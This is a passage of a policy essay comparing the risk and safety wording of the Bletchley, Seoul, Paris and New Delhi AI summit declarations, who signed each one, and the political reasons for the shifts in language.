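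The scholars Tasioulas, Cofone and Green took the opposite view in *The Paris AI Summit*, a post on Oxford University's AI ethics blog. They welcomed the move away from "AI safety" rhetoric that had "focused on existential threats", and thought the Paris text reflected more widely shared concerns, such as human rights, sustainability and especially the future of work. They noted that calls for regulation in the name of safety often come from large companies that would benefit if rules kept new competitors out. But they still saw the summit as a missed opportunity, because the leading democracies had failed to agree on a common approach to regulation.

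The Oxford scholars are right that the Paris statement deals with matters neglected at Bletchley. The Bletchley Declaration does not mention job losses or AI's energy use, whereas the governments in Paris discussed work and energy. But "focused on existential threats" describes the speeches and papers around Bletchley better than it describes the declaration itself.

Nor did dropping frontier risk make governments bolder about the harms AI was already doing. As Transformer observed, the draft went no further on jobs and energy than setting up "observatories" to study them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had welcomed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, attended the Paris summit and found discussion of current harms "notably muted" too. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote about it for a London defence think tank, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*

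### New Delhi: "security aspects"

The declaration that governments adopted at the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026 does not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "frontier". The closest it comes to a warning is a statement, under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important" (Ministry of External Affairs, India, 2026).

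The Bletchley Declaration had described "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" as "especially urgent". The similarity could be a coincidence, since "deepening our understanding" is a common phrase. If a drafter did copy it, they left out the references to risk and urgency.

The New Delhi text also uses the word "humanity", which does not appear in the Bletchley Declaration. All three uses are hopeful. The text refers to AI that would "serve humanity" and to benefits "shared by humanity", and it ends with "a prosperous future for humanity".

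Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) argues that safety still played a part in New Delhi, citing sessions on testing, Bengio's presentation of the scientific report and the declaration's support for "secure, trustworthy and robust AI". This is a fair account of the meeting, but it reads more into the declaration than the wording supports. A system can be secure against attackers and still act against its users' intentions, which was the control problem that the Bletchley signatories had recognised.

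The New Delhi Declaration appeared late on a Saturday, a day later than most people had expected, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The delay did not affect the passage on security, which has the same wording in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that member states received on 10 February.

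### Who signed

| | Bletchley | Seoul Declaration | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, not counting the EU | 28 | 10 | 27 | 58 | 90 |
| How many of the 28 Bletchley countries | 28 | 10 | 25 | 22 | 26 |
| China | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The EU joined all five. The Paris figures come from the list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), which includes 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* gives the number of countries as 61.

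Counts for the New Delhi Declaration vary because governments kept joining. It had 88 countries and organisations on 21 February. Construction World's *More Countries Join New Delhi Declaration On AI Impact* (2026) reports that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then brought the total to 91. The Indian ministry's list now has 92, two of which are the EU and a UN agricultural fund.

Eighteen of the 28 Bletchley countries, and the EU, later endorsed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, the Paris statement and the New Delhi declaration. They include Australia, Canada, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, as well as France and India, which hosted the two later summits. All of them accepted "catastrophic" at Bletchley and "severe" in Seoul, and then two texts with neither word. The loss of governments that had supported the warning therefore does not explain why it disappeared.

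Most of the countries that stayed out of one text joined a later one. China signed neither Seoul text but signed in Paris. The United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris but endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did Israel, the Philippines and Saudi Arabia, which are also absent from the Canadian list. By 2026 the summit declarations had dropped almost all of Bletchley's language on danger, but only Nigeria and Türkiye, of the original 28 countries, were missing from the New Delhi list.

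### Changes of host and of government

The change of host is the best-supported explanation for the wording in Paris. Britain had called its meeting a safety summit and co-chaired the one in Seoul. France called its meeting an "action" summit and widened the agenda to investment, culture and work. Anne Bouverot, who led the preparations, dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction", according to Transformer. An organiser with that opinion would have had no reason to put "catastrophic" or "severe" in the first draft.

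The American government had also changed when President Trump took office on 20 January 2025. Ó hÉigeartaigh mentions a Times report that the United States insisted the Paris statement not refer to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. *The Paris Summit* (Torchio, 2025) describes the same three objections.

If the Americans made these demands, they achieved little. The final text mentions the UN several times and the effect of AI on the environment. It does not mention existential risk, but neither did the draft of 30 January, so American pressure could explain that omission only if it came within ten days of the inauguration. The demand also concerned the word "existential", which governments had not used at Bletchley. Nothing public shows that Washington objected to "catastrophic" or "severe".

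Britain also had a new government, elected in July 2024, but it still believed in the danger. Ó hÉigeartaigh quotes Labour's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, as saying that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". Britain said it did not sign in Paris because the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on the "harder questions around national security". Taken at face value, this means Britain refused partly because the Paris text had dropped the Bletchley warning.

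Tasioulas and colleagues doubted this. They thought Britain wanted to stay close to the United States and preferred lighter regulation. Britain's later conduct gives some support to their view. The New Delhi text is no stronger on national security than the Paris one, but Britain endorsed it once the United States had.

In New Delhi, India and the United States both had reasons to prefer a declaration without warnings. India wanted to speak for countries that feared missing out on AI, and it opened the summit to 300,000 people. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the meeting that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. But the declaration repeatedly describes its initiatives as voluntary or non-binding and does not mention the United Nations, and Brookings suggests that Washington may be open to cooperation on those terms. Any specific warning would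 also have needed the consent of many more governments than in 2023, since 90 countries were involved, including Russia and Iran.

### Testing the "window"

Clifford thought the Bletchley Declaration had been possible only in a brief period when China felt behind in AI. In the ChinaTalk interview, he liked the idea that "we captured something in writing from that window of time", and hoped it would be a bridge to less certain times. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, was less impressed, saying it was not hard to get people to call a new technology important and that setting limits would be the difficult part.

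The summit record is consistent with Clifford's claim that later conditions were worse. Only two of the five texts, Bletchley and New Delhi, have the endorsement of both China and the United States, and the New Delhi text contains no warning. Clifford doubted that even Bletchley's thin agreement would have been possible in May 2024. China attended the Seoul summit that month but signed neither of its texts.

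The Seoul texts, however, added material that China might have refused while still accepting the sentence on catastrophic harm. The leaders pledged to promote "democratic values", which China would have been unlikely to endorse. The ministers asked for more than the Bletchley signatories had, including thresholds for severe risk and outside evaluation of models.

Clifford's explanation, that China took part because it felt behind, looks weaker than the prediction. By February 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had made rapid progress, yet China signed in Paris and again in New Delhi. The United States, under a new president, did not sign in Paris. But the Paris and New Delhi texts did not commit China to any statement about frontier risk, so its signatures do not show that it would still accept "catastrophic". Nothing public shows that anyone proposed the word to China or the United States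 after 2023.

The declaration served only briefly as the bridge Clifford had hoped for. Ministers in Seoul built on it six months later, but governments in Paris praised only the summit that produced it, and the New Delhi text does not mention Bletchley. The written wording was still useful to critics in 2025, who could quote to the French hosts a warning that France had accepted.

Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. If China and the United States both endorsed a warning of catastrophic harm there, it would show that such agreement was still possible after 2023.
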